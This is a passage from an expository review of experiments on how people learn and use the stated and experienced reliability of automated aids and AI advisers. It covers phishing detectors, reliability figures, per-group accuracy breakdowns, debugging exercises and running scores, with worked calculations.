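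*Conveying automation reliability and automation error type* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2018), a follow-up experiment with 510 people, also varied the kind of error. Participants classified 20 emails with a detector that was right on 60% or 90% of them. Its errors were either all false alarms (legitimate emails it flagged) or all misses (phishing emails it passed as legitimate). Participants could learn the detector's reliability from an exact percentage or from immediate feedback.

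Participants judged the emails more accurately with the better detector and with feedback. Describing the detector's reliability had no effect on accuracy by itself. The researchers still list description among the things that improved performance, and they recommend showing both a reliability figure and feedback when an aid is reliable. Both statements can be true if the description helped only in combination with something else.

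Participants agreed less with a detector that raised false alarms than with one that missed phishing emails. When the 60% detector's errors were misses, participants agreed with it more than was appropriate, and feedback reduced this excess agreement. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

Some of the extra agreement may have been coincidence. Suppose that half of the 20 emails are phishing, and that someone who ignores the detector recognizes 80% of the legitimate emails and 60% of the phishing ones. A detector that is 60% accurate makes eight errors on the 20 emails.

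| | If all eight errors are misses | If all eight are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the detector judges correctly | 10 legitimate, 2 phishing | 10 phishing, 2 legitimate |
| Expected agreement on these | 8 + 1.2 | 6 + 1.6 |
| Expected agreement on its errors | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 12.4 of 20 (62%) | 9.2 of 20 (46%) |

She agrees more often with the detector that misses phishing because she tends to miss it too. This agreement is dangerous even though it is not a sign of trust, because nothing alerts her to the phishing emails that both miss. Feedback reveals those emails and shows her that she is worse at spotting phishing than she thought. Both detectors are 60% accurate, so stating their accuracy would not tell her which mistakes to expect from each.

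### A wrong figure over several days

The figures in the phishing experiments were true. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) studied the effects of false figures over time in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some read that it was 90% reliable, some 75%, and some 60%. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

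At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had read. Those who had read that it was 90% reliable soon corrected their estimate, which after the first day did not differ significantly from the true 75% in either experiment. Those who had read 60% continued to underestimate the aid until the end, even after four days.

The stated figures of 90% and 60% are equally far from the actual 75%, but 90% is easier to disprove. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes two and a half times as many errors as a 90% aid would, and errors are strong evidence against the higher figure. In a typical run, with a quarter of the answers wrong, the evidence favours 75% over 90% by about 20 to 1 after 32 cases. It takes about 60 cases to favour 75% over 60% as strongly. A careful user would therefore abandon the high figure first. But this difference explains a short delay in correcting the low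 figure better than a lasting error, unless participants saw very few cases a day.

People may also react too strongly to errors. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they expect machines to make no mistakes. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, summarized in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, participants tended to trust an unfamiliar aid at first but trusted it less after working with it, even when it performed better than they did.

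In summarizing their results, Barg-Walkow and Rogers report lasting underestimates only among people who had read that the aid was 60% reliable. A general tendency to underestimate aids should have affected everyone, including people who had read the true figure of 75%.

Similarly, in the second speed-dating experiment, the stated figure still had a detectable effect after a perfect score but not after a poor one. In both cases, a low description seems to have kept more of its effect after good performance than a high description did after poor performance. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ.

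### Why beliefs changed more than use

The false figures changed what people believed about the aid, but the groups hardly differed in how they used it. Use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. Barg-Walkow and Rogers measured both compliance, which in this field usually means acting on an aid's alarms, and reliance, which usually means taking no action when the aid is silent.

In the speed-dating and game-show experiments, by contrast, stated figures did change what people did. Those participants had only one task to do, so a heavier workload might explain the difference. Suppose checking the aid's answer costs a user c points on her other task and catching an error gains her v points. If she believes that the aid is right with probability r, she should check whenever

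1 − r > c / v.

The left side is 0.40 for someone who believes the aid is 60% reliable, 0.25 at 75% and 0.10 at 90%. None of them should check if a check loses half of what catching an error gains, and all of them should if it loses a twentieth. People who read different statements should choose differently only when the ratio of loss to gain is between 0.10 and 0.40. After the people who read 90% corrected their beliefs, that range would have narrowed to 0.25 to 0.40 at most.

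People with different beliefs about an aid can still have the same best course of action, as in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model of the game show.

Figures can still be useful when people have a second task. Du and colleagues' participants also had two tasks, and the kind of figure they received affected what they did. But the most helpful figures were separate ones for alarms and silences, and a single overall figure is less likely to have such an effect.

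The length of the experiments could also matter. If the groups used the aid differently only in the first hour, averages over two or four days would hide the difference. But this can't be the full explanation, because people who had read the 60% figure still thought less of the aid at the end, yet used it about as much as the others.

Feedback is also only a partial explanation. In the game-show experiment, and before the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments, a stated figure was the only direct evidence of accuracy that people had. But Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants must have noticed at least some of the aid's errors, or they could not have corrected the stated 90% so accurately. Noticing errors explains why an inflated figure would soon stop affecting what they did, but not why people who continued to underestimate the aid went on using it.

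Of these explanations, only workload accounts for a lasting difference in belief without a difference in use, but it is still a conjecture. An experiment could test it by giving people the same aid and the same false figures while varying whether they have a second task and whether they receive feedback.

### Following a reliability that changes

A stated figure can also become false after people have started to rely on it. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) studied how people notice such changes. Students at the University of Western Australia classified vessels on a maritime display according to a set of rules, and accepted or rejected an automated recommendation for each vessel. After learning the right answer, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the aid was to be right next time.

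In the first experiment, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 vessels for one group and 60% for the other. For the remaining 80 vessels, it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody announced the change. Barg-Walkow and Rogers used the same three percentages, but here people experienced the 90% or 60% instead of reading it.

Across the three maritime experiments, average estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but did not fully reach it. The most recent case had a large effect on estimates, which were noticeably lower just after an error than just after a correct answer.

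A 2024 reanalysis of 240 participants' estimates compared eight models of how people might learn a reliability. One of the most successful was the delta rule, which psychologists use for many kinds of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one case moves the estimate. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 90% and has a learning rate of 0.05. An error lowers her estimate to 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and a right answer then raises it to about 86.2%.

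A model called the two-kernel delta rule did better still and had the most support in seven of the eight experimental conditions. It assumes that a person keeps two estimates, one with a low learning rate and one with a high one. She normally goes by the slow estimate, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, she goes by the fast one.

The table shows how this works with illustrative learning rates of 0.05 and 0.40 and a threshold of 25 percentage points.

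| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| right | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| wrong | 86% | 56% | 56% |
| wrong | 82% | 34% | 34% |
| right | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| right | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| right | 84% | 86% | 84% |

Her estimate collapses after two errors in a row and mostly recovers after one right answer. The reanalysis favoured this model because a single learning rate could not reproduce both the sharp reaction to the latest case and the slow drift over many cases.

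The large reaction also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Research on gambles suggests that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, while research on automation suggests that people react too strongly to an aid's mistakes. Both can be true of the same person if she gives recent cases the most weight. She would then underestimate the risk of an error during most of a long run of right answers, and overestimate it just after an error.

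The delta rule also implies that a stated figure loses influence with each new case. If a person starts from that figure, its weight in her estimate after n cases is (1 − α)^n, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, the weight falls to about half after 14 cases and to 5% after 60. At 0.40, it is below 1% after ten.

By comparison, a user who follows the combining formula, (wNs + k) / (wN + n), gives the stated figure a share of wN / (wN + n). If she treats the figure as worth 20 of her own cases, its share is still 25% after she has seen 60 cases. One of the eight models works like this formula, since it holds the aid's reliability constant and counts all cases equally. In every condition, it was the best model for at most 9% of the people who had a clear best model.

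Discounting old cases makes sense if the aid may change, but it makes a person's estimate less precise if the aid stays the same. With a learning rate (α) of 0.05, her estimate never becomes more precise than an average over 39 cases, however long she uses the aid. With a rate of 0.40, the limit is four cases. The general formula for this limit is (2 − α) / α.

In the maritime experiments, the strong reaction to the latest case was also a mistake in a narrower sense, because the researchers had fixed the number of right answers in each short block, for example at six out of eight. If the aid got the first vessel wrong, it would be right on six of the other seven, or 86%. Participants didn't know this, but if they had, an error should have slightly raised their expectations for the next few vessels. Outside the laboratory, a mistake is more often a sign of further trouble.

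Individuals differed a great deal. One model clearly fit best for 83% of participants, but it was not always the delta rule or its two-speed version. Some people seem to have kept their estimate until they had strong evidence against it, then changed it all at once. For between 7% and 47% of those with a clear best model, depending on the condition, the best fit was a model with no learning at all. The analysis covers only people's estimates, not how those estimates affected whether they accepted the aid's advice.

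Nor does the delta rule explain the lasting effect of a low statement. With the same learning rate for everybody, people who start at 90% and people who start at 60% approach a true 75% equally fast. Suppose that errors count twice as much as right answers. Estimates would then settle around

0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 60%,

which fits the people who had read 60%, but those who had read 90% should have ended up there as well. To explain a lasting difference, the statement must have affected how people interpreted later cases. Someone who has read that an aid is often wrong may take each error as confirmation and each right answer as luck, for example, though no one has tested this.

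Trust ratings can also fail to track reliability. Participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) got immediate feedback while an aid became steadily better or worse. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but trust decreased in both groups. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) suggests why this could happen even with an improving aid: people who begin with a poor aid may never trust it much. A bad first impression may therefore be hard to correct whether it comes from a description or from experience.

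### Outweighed, forgotten or out of date

The claim that accuracy information fades unless someone renews it can mean three things. A user may remember the stated figure but give more weight to what she has seen since. She may forget the figure. Or the figure may become wrong because the system has changed, even if she still remembers and believes it.

The quick correction of the 90% statement is probably an example of the first. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants used the aid, saw that it was less reliable than stated, and revised their estimates to match. This kind of decay is desirable when the cases users have seen resemble later ones. It also requires users to see the system's errors, so it can't help those who never find out which answers were wrong.

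None of these experiments measured forgetting. To measure it, researchers would have to let people work for several days without feedback and then ask them to recall the figure, or compare people who saw reminders with people who did not. The lasting effect of the 60% statement suggests that an impression can persist for days, perhaps even after people forget the number. But some of Loconte and colleagues' participants could not identify the AI's accuracy even at the end of a single session, though they may never have learned it.

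The maritime experiments deal with the third kind. In the last of them, participants read at the start that the aid's past performance indicated 90% reliability. This was true for the first 40 vessels. For the next 40, the aid was right only 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. It then returned to 90%. Participants could notice the drop and the recovery because they learned the right answer after every vessel.

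Without those answers, a user would have no direct sign that the figure was no longer accurate. A reminder can help if she has forgotten the figure, but if the system has changed, she needs a new measurement, because repeating the old figure only reinforces the error.

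## Track records broken down by kind of task

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office checks claims with an AI that is right on 80% of them. Out of 400 claims, 300 come from employees, and the AI is right on 95% of these. The other 100 come from self-employed people, and the AI is right on only 35% of those. The clerk is right on 70% of both kinds.

| What the clerk does | Right on 300 employee claims | Right on 100 self-employed claims | Right on all 400 |
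|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own answers | 210 | 70 | 280 (70%) |
| Follows the AI on every claim | 285 | 35 | 320 (80%) |
| Follows the AI on employee claims only | 285 | 70 | 355 (89%) |

If she knows only the total, her best policy is to follow the AI on every claim, which gains her 40 right answers. The breakdown gains her another 35 because it shows her which claims to decide herself.

The breakdown doesn't have to be precise. If the developers tested the AI on 200 claims, the 35% comes from only about 50 of them, and the true figure could easily be between about 20% and 50%. That whole range is below the clerk's own 70%, so her best policy stays the same.

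Her own record on each kind of claim matters too. Suppose she also finds self-employed claims hard, and her 70% accuracy is made up of 80% on employee claims and 40% on self-employed claims. She would then get 325 claims right by following the AI only on employee claims, only five more than by following it on every claim. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes a related argument with a mathematical model, in which the benefit of an AI depends on both its accuracy and how far its evidence overlaps with the person's.

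Real users rarely follow a better AI everywhere. If a person with accuracy h switches to the answer of an AI with accuracy a in a random share s of their disagreements, her final accuracy is

h + s × (a − h).

Participants in the loan study switched to the AI's answer in about 42% of disagreements. If the clerk is right on 70% of both kinds of claim on her own and switches in 40% of her disagreements with the AI, she gets 240 employee claims and 56 self-employed claims right, or 296 in all. A breakdown could lead her to stop switching on self-employed claims, which would raise her total to 310, or to follow the AI on every employee claim, which would raise it to 341. For someone who relies on the AI too little, learning where it is strong can add about three times as many correct claims as learning where it is weak.

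### Telling people where a model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people can use such a breakdown. They define a behaviour description as details of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases, for example that it is 20% accurate on them. They recruited 225 US workers on Mechanical Turk and gave each 30 cases from one of three tasks.

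| Task | Possible answers | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Ten kinds of scene | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Photographs of birds | Ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

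The other 20 cases were ordinary, and the AI was right on 19 of them. The researchers scripted its answers to produce these numbers. For each task, one group of about 25 people worked alone. Another saw the AI's predictions and read beforehand that it was 90% accurate. A third group got the same information plus a description on each of the ten cases from the AI's weak groups. They therefore didn't have to work out which cases the description applied to, whereas users of a published table would.

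The table compares both AI groups with the people who worked alone. The percentage-point differences are midpoints of the confidence intervals that Cabrera and colleagues report.

| Task | All 30 cases | The 20 ordinary cases | The ten weak cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 14 points higher with descriptions; no significant gain from predictions alone | About 14 points higher with predictions alone, 21 with descriptions | No significant differences |
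| Satellite images | No significant differences | About 5 points higher in both AI groups | No significant differences |
| Birds | 8 points higher with descriptions; no significant gain from predictions alone | Significantly higher in both AI groups | Woodpeckers: lower with predictions alone than in either other group; wrens: no significant differences |

The descriptions gave people a clear advantage over seeing the predictions alone only on the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, but the AI's wrong answers misled them, and the descriptions reversed this effect. Across all 30 cases, people with descriptions did not score significantly higher than people with predictions alone in any task. The overall gains in the table are relative to having no AI.

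In the satellite task, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, so they could spot the AI's mistakes without a warning. The hotel reviews were much harder, and people working alone were right 56% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think participants with descriptions knew the AI was likely to be wrong on certain reviews but not whether to overrule it.

Yet people could have used these warnings by reversing the AI's verdicts. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of a group, the opposite of its verdict is right on 80%. Someone who reversed every verdict that came with a warning and accepted the others would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. People averaged about 70%, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. People in the face experiment also failed to exploit an AI that was wrong nine times in ten,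 but nobody had told them how often it was wrong, whereas people here were shown the figure. Cabrera and colleagues suggest testing descriptions that name a likely alternative answer, which would spare people from having to work it out themselves.

### More reliance outside the weak groups

Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to help on cases where the AI was weak, but the more consistent effect was on ordinary cases, which had no description. People seemed to rely on the AI more in those cases. The researchers explain that an AI seems more dependable when its errors belong to a few well-defined groups.

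This can be a reasonable response. The AI made eight mistakes in 30 cases, seven of them in the weak groups. Without the descriptions, a user who sensed that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time had reason to doubt every prediction. With them, she could attribute most of the errors to the marked cases and infer that an unmarked prediction was more likely than average to be correct. For a user who otherwise relies on an AI too little, this is the more valuable of the clerk's two improvements.

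The evidence for it is weak, however. On the ordinary reviews, people with descriptions were about 7 points more accurate than people with predictions alone, which would add about 5 points to their score on all 30. On the ordinary satellite images, the difference was about 1 point. Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between the two AI groups on the ordinary cases of any task. They also inferred reliance from accuracy. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the AI's, so the switch fraction cannot be calculated.

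The stated 90% accuracy also didn't match what people saw, since the AI was right on only 73% of their cases. An AI with the same strengths and weaknesses would be 90% accurate overall if the groups it was weak on made up about 8% of its cases instead of a third. All AI users read the same figure, so the mismatch doesn't directly favour one group of users. But it may have made the descriptions more useful than they would be next to an accurate figure, because they helped explain errors that people wouldn't expect from an AI that is right 90% of the time.

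People also needed time to use the descriptions. In the reviews task, both AI groups began with similar accuracy. The group with descriptions then improved by an average of 0.6 percentage points per case, or about 18 points from the first case to the last. Ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not differ significantly between the groups.

### A total against a record for similar cases

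Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, included both a plain accuracy figure and a breakdown in the same experiment. Their 272 participants saw a few facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and decided whether that person earned more or less than $80,000 a year. They made ten practice decisions, then 40 more for a bonus. The AI was right in 80% of cases in both phases.

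One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's predictions. A third also read that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The fifth saw the overall accuracy of 80% and, with each prediction, the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals".

To produce this last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict which cases the AI would get right. Each branch ended in a group of similar people, and the displayed record was the AI's accuracy for that group. The tree was a rough guide, able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 66% of the time.

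The table's last three columns show the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its predictions. Odds are the number of times people followed the AI divided by the number of times they did not. A wrong answer counts as overconfident if its figures were above 80%, and as suitably doubtful if they were below.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong and overconfident | AI wrong and suitably doubtful |
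|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Predictions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions and the 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Predictions and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Predictions and record for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Showing the overall accuracy figure of 80% seems to have raised reliance by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, though the increases for wrong answers were not significant. This is expected, since the figure is the same for every case. Showing the AI's record for similar people made reliance more selective, in that people followed its right answers more and its doubtful wrong answers less. But they also followed its overconfident wrong answers more, so they were reacting to the displayed number and had no separate sense of when the AI was wrong.

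On average, people with the detailed record scored 1.9 points higher than people with the plain figure, or about three quarters of a decision in 40. Behzad and colleagues did not test this difference directly, and their standard errors imply that it was not significant. With groups of about 50, the experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five. People with the detailed record did significantly better than people without an AI, while people with the plain figure did not. People with the detailed record did no better than people with the confidence scores.

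The plain figure could not have helped much in this experiment. People were right 78% of the time alone, and following every prediction would have given them 80%. They could do much better than that only by relying on the AI selectively, so the task favoured the breakdown. But the researchers also chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a reassuring figure. In the clerk's office, only 15 of the AI's 80 errors fall among employee claims. A breakdown that separated good and bad cases that well would mislead people less often.

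Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so the experiment can't show how much the breakdown would help people who get no experienced feedback.

### Beliefs that carry over to another task

Without a breakdown, people may apply what they learn about an AI on one kind of task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 participants and a simulated AI assistant that did three jobs. It was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each job, with the jobs in random order. On each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

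People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. This correlation doesn't show that experience carried over, because some people may be more optimistic about AI in every task. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the relationship nearly disappeared (0.4 points for every 10, not significant). But that test had only two transitions between tasks per person, and it is biased downwards because someone who happens to start the second task optimistic tends to end it with a higher estimate too.

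The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task provides stronger evidence, because it depended on the random task order. Participants' starting estimates of the AI's accuracy were about 5 points higher if it had just been right 90% of the time than if it had been right 30% of the time, so experience carried over only slightly. A one-point difference on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation was associated with a larger difference in starting estimates, about 8 points.

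The effect on delegation should be even smaller. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they felt more confident in themselves. Given the strength of the first relationship, a 5-point rise in their estimate of its accuracy would increase delegation by at most two or three percentage points. Biswas and colleagues did not directly test whether accuracy in one task changed delegation in the next.

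Within a task, people learned slowly. They changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. To apply this standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the researchers calculated how firmly each person held their estimate by asking how one right or one wrong answer would change it. Errors in this measurement would also make people seem slow to learn, so they may account for some of the shortfall.

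Every trial had feedback, so these results indicate what a displayed record would have to match. The table shows what accuracy someone would expect after ten trials of each task if she began it expecting 70%, as firmly as if she had already seen five cases.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Her estimate by Bayes' rule | Her estimate if she moves half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30% | 43% | 57% |
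| Travel plans | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Questions about pictures | 90% | 83% | 77% |

After seven errors in ten, she would still expect the grammar advice to be right more often than wrong. A record listing 30%, 60% and 90% would give her better estimates before the first case, if she believed it. Biswas and colleagues recommend reliability indicators for separate domains but did not test any.

Participants delegated more often in the travel and picture tasks than in the grammar task, even when their beliefs about the AI were the same, possibly because they found those tasks harder. The AI's accuracy on each task was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the task.

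### Looking for the weaknesses oneself

A provider could also let users discover a model's weaknesses by examining its mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such an exercise with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it. For each review, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict with ten highlighted words that had influenced it, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews each time, but participants were not told this.

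Three of the four groups spent the middle part "debugging" the AI on eight more reviews, four of which it got wrong. They corrected highlighting they thought was misleading and judged whether the AI's verdict was right, then learned the answer and which corrections they had missed. One group saw the reviews in random order, one saw the best advice first, and one saw the worst advice first. The control group worked on the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

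| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement fraction | 68% | 66% |
| Switch fraction | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People relied on the AI less after debugging. They accepted fewer of its useful corrections and were no better at resisting its mistakes. The switch fraction fell most in the group that saw the worst advice first, from 39% to 29%. In the three debugging groups together, only the drop in correct answers was statistically significant.

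He and colleagues think that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made people underrate it. But participants already underrated it before debugging. They guessed that it had been right on about 6.0 of the ten reviews before debugging and 5.9 afterwards, so their estimates hardly changed while their switching fell. Fatigue could also explain the decline, since the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that debugging caused the decline.

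If it did, people may have had a sensible reason. They learned the truth in only eight cases, and the AI was right in four of them. Someone who took these cases as typical would estimate the AI's accuracy at 50% and keep her own answers. The researchers had chosen an even mix to show both strengths and weaknesses, but this makes an 80% accurate AI look much worse than it is. A demonstration of failures therefore needs to state how common they are.

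The eight reviews also gave people little chance to learn where the AI was weak, because He et al. did not choose the AI's errors to illustrate a particular kind of review, such as short ones. A participant could discover that the AI made mistakes without learning how to recognize the next one. Cabrera et al., by contrast, gave participants descriptions of the cases where the AI was weak.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed an algorithm for the separate problem of finding groups of cases that people can recognize and on which the AI performs poorly. It searches for groups of similar cases on which people should change how they use the AI, which can include groups on which they trust it too little. A language model then describes each group in ordinary words, and people learn the resulting rules before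 they start work. In experiments on finding objects in images and answering questions, this training could make people more accurate with the AI.

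## Running scores and periodic feedback rounds

Developers can write descriptions and training exercises before anyone uses the system, but a score based on the user's own work has to be updated during use. It can appear as a running score or as a summary after each block of tasks, which gives totals without showing which answers were right. A feedback round shows the right answers, but only for a small batch of cases.

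### The price of known answers

The work involved depends on how many known answers each of these needs, and how soon. Suppose the benefits clerk checks 1,000 claims a year, and a senior colleague needs 15 minutes to establish the right answer to one. A running score that covers every claim takes 250 hours of the colleague's time a year. Summaries after every 100 claims take the same total time, though the colleague can choose when to do the work. Rounds of 20 claims after every 200 take 25 hours a year.

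A round takes even less work if the provider prepares one set of 20 claims and gives it to every clerk, as long as the claims resemble the clerks' own work.

Checking fewer cases makes the score less certain. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its score in one round of 20 cases will usually fall within about 18 percentage points of 80%. Its combined score over five such rounds will usually fall within 8 points.

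In some work, people find out whether an AI was right just by doing the job. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for app companies. An AI tool suggested when to work and estimated the earnings, and the drivers' trust depended on how accurate those estimates seemed. Keeping a running score of the tool's accuracy would take almost no effort there. It may be impossible for the historical, interpersonal and political questions that, as Jones and colleagues point out, are never settled.

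### The AI's earnings beside one's own

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a running score in a simulated bread shop. Participants decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 days, those working with an AI entered an order, saw its recommendation and chose between the two. One group also saw the AI's cumulative earnings next to their own. Another got the recommendations with only general information about the AI. Three more groups read explanations of the AI, and a control group worked without it. The analysis covers 609 people.

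Demand was steady for half of the participants (450 to 550 loaves a day) and volatile for the other half (50 to 950).

| | Recommendations only | Recommendations and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's order, all participants | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Took the AI's order, steady demand | 40.1% | 41.2% |
| Took the AI's order, volatile demand | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| Trust out of 7, all participants | 4.09 | 4.84 |
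| Trust out of 7, steady demand | 4.74 | 5.23 |
| Trust out of 7, volatile demand | 3.49 | 4.48 |

People who saw the running score of earnings trusted the AI more, by nearly half a standard deviation. They also used it on a larger share of days, by 3 percentage points, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.44). With 95 people in one group and 127 in the other, the true difference could range from about 4 points lower to 10 points higher.

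Even the effect on trust is somewhat uncertain, because Altintas and colleagues recruited the earnings group in September 2022 and the other groups in May, so the groups may have differed. After adjusting for how much each person trusted AI beforehand, a difference of about 0.7 points remained. Participants gave their ratings after ten further days without the AI, so the effect outlasted the display.

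The experiment could not test whether the score helped people judge when to rely on the AI, because almost nobody had a reason not to follow it. Of the 609 participants, 52 earned more than the AI. Following it every day would have earned people about 3% more in the steady market and 27% more in the volatile one. Participants kept their own order on about half of the days, even though the earnings display showed them how far behind they were.

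The running score may have taken time to affect behavior. In the researchers' regression, the earnings group began by using the AI about 4 points less often than the group with recommendations only, and ended by using it about 10 points more often. A delay would make sense because luck affects one day's profit much more than a 30-day total. But AI use among people who read explanations rose relative to the recommendations-only group at nearly the same rate, so the earnings display may not explain the change.

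A cumulative total is also slow to show a drop in accuracy, a weakness this experiment could not reveal because the AI performed well throughout. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the clerk's first 180 claims, then on only 70% of the next 20. The running total would still be about 88%, but a separate score for the latest 20 claims would be about 14. An AI that was still 90% accurate would have less than a 5% chance of scoring 15 or lower, while one that had dropped to 70% would score that low about three times in four.

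### A summary after every block

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested summaries with a task that required selective reliance. Students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They were correct about 95% of the time on easier displays and barely better than chance on harder ones. If they accepted a one-second wait, they could ask an algorithm that they knew was correct on 70% of both kinds. The best strategy was to ask on every harder display and never on an easier one, which meant asking half the time.

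In the second experiment, some of the 162 students practised on both easier and harder displays, and others only on the easier ones. In the test, they did up to six blocks of 80 displays without being told any of the right answers. After each block, half of them saw their accuracy on each kind of display and how many times they had asked for help.

| Practice | Asked the algorithm, with summaries | Asked the algorithm, without summaries |
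|---|---|---|
| Easier and harder displays | 27% | 21% |
| Easier displays only | 15% | 24% |

The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. They seem to have encouraged students who had practised on harder displays to ask and discouraged the others, and the difference between the effects was significant (p = 0.016). Liang and colleagues suspect that students new to the harder displays used the summaries to track their own progress. The screen showed their own past scores but not the algorithm's, so it may have encouraged them to try to beat their last result when they should have asked for help.

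The third experiment, with 65 students, added the algorithm's score to the summary. One group also read that asking on every harder display would get 70% of those displays right, and after each block they saw how much they would have gained by doing so. This group asked on 56% of harder displays and the other group on 47%, a difference that was not significant. Students with the same practice in the second experiment had asked on 40%. The algorithm's score may explain the higher rates, but Liang and colleagues also changed the payment scheme and included no group without summaries.

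Students in the third experiment also asked for help on 11% to 17% of easier displays, up from 8%, although they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues think some were testing the algorithm on displays where they could see the right answer. Such tests give users feedback that the provider doesn't have to supply. They were a good guide to the harder displays here because the algorithm was equally accurate on both kinds. A user who tests a chatbot on easy questions learns less about how it does on hard ones.

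### Feedback on every case

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn and colleagues gave people the individual results that a summary leaves out. Participants estimated how likely each of ten couples was to want a second date, then revised the estimate after seeing the AI's. Some learned the outcome after each revision. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people, and measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

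weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. Ahn and colleagues call this weight behavioural trust, though it measures reliance.

Showing people the correct answer after every case raised the weight they gave the AI's advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. But it reduced their errors by only 0.16 and 0.05, and the second reduction was not significant.

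Ahn and colleagues attribute this to extreme reactions. With feedback, people moved past the AI's estimate in 21% of cases instead of 8%, and away from it in 7% instead of 3%. Moving away made people less accurate, but moving past the estimate did less harm than their account implies, since accuracy kept improving until people had moved about twice as far as needed to match the AI.

This is partly because they measured error as the distance between the estimate and an outcome of 0 or 100. Someone who thinks a second date is 70% likely has an expected error of 42 points if she answers 70, but only 30 if she answers 100.

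When moving towards the AI had made an estimate worse, people with feedback gave its advice less weight on the next couple, and their next error was larger. People without feedback did not reduce their reliance in this way, but their next error also tended to be somewhat larger (p = 0.053). They could not know that the advice had hurt them, so part of the effect on accuracy may have another cause.

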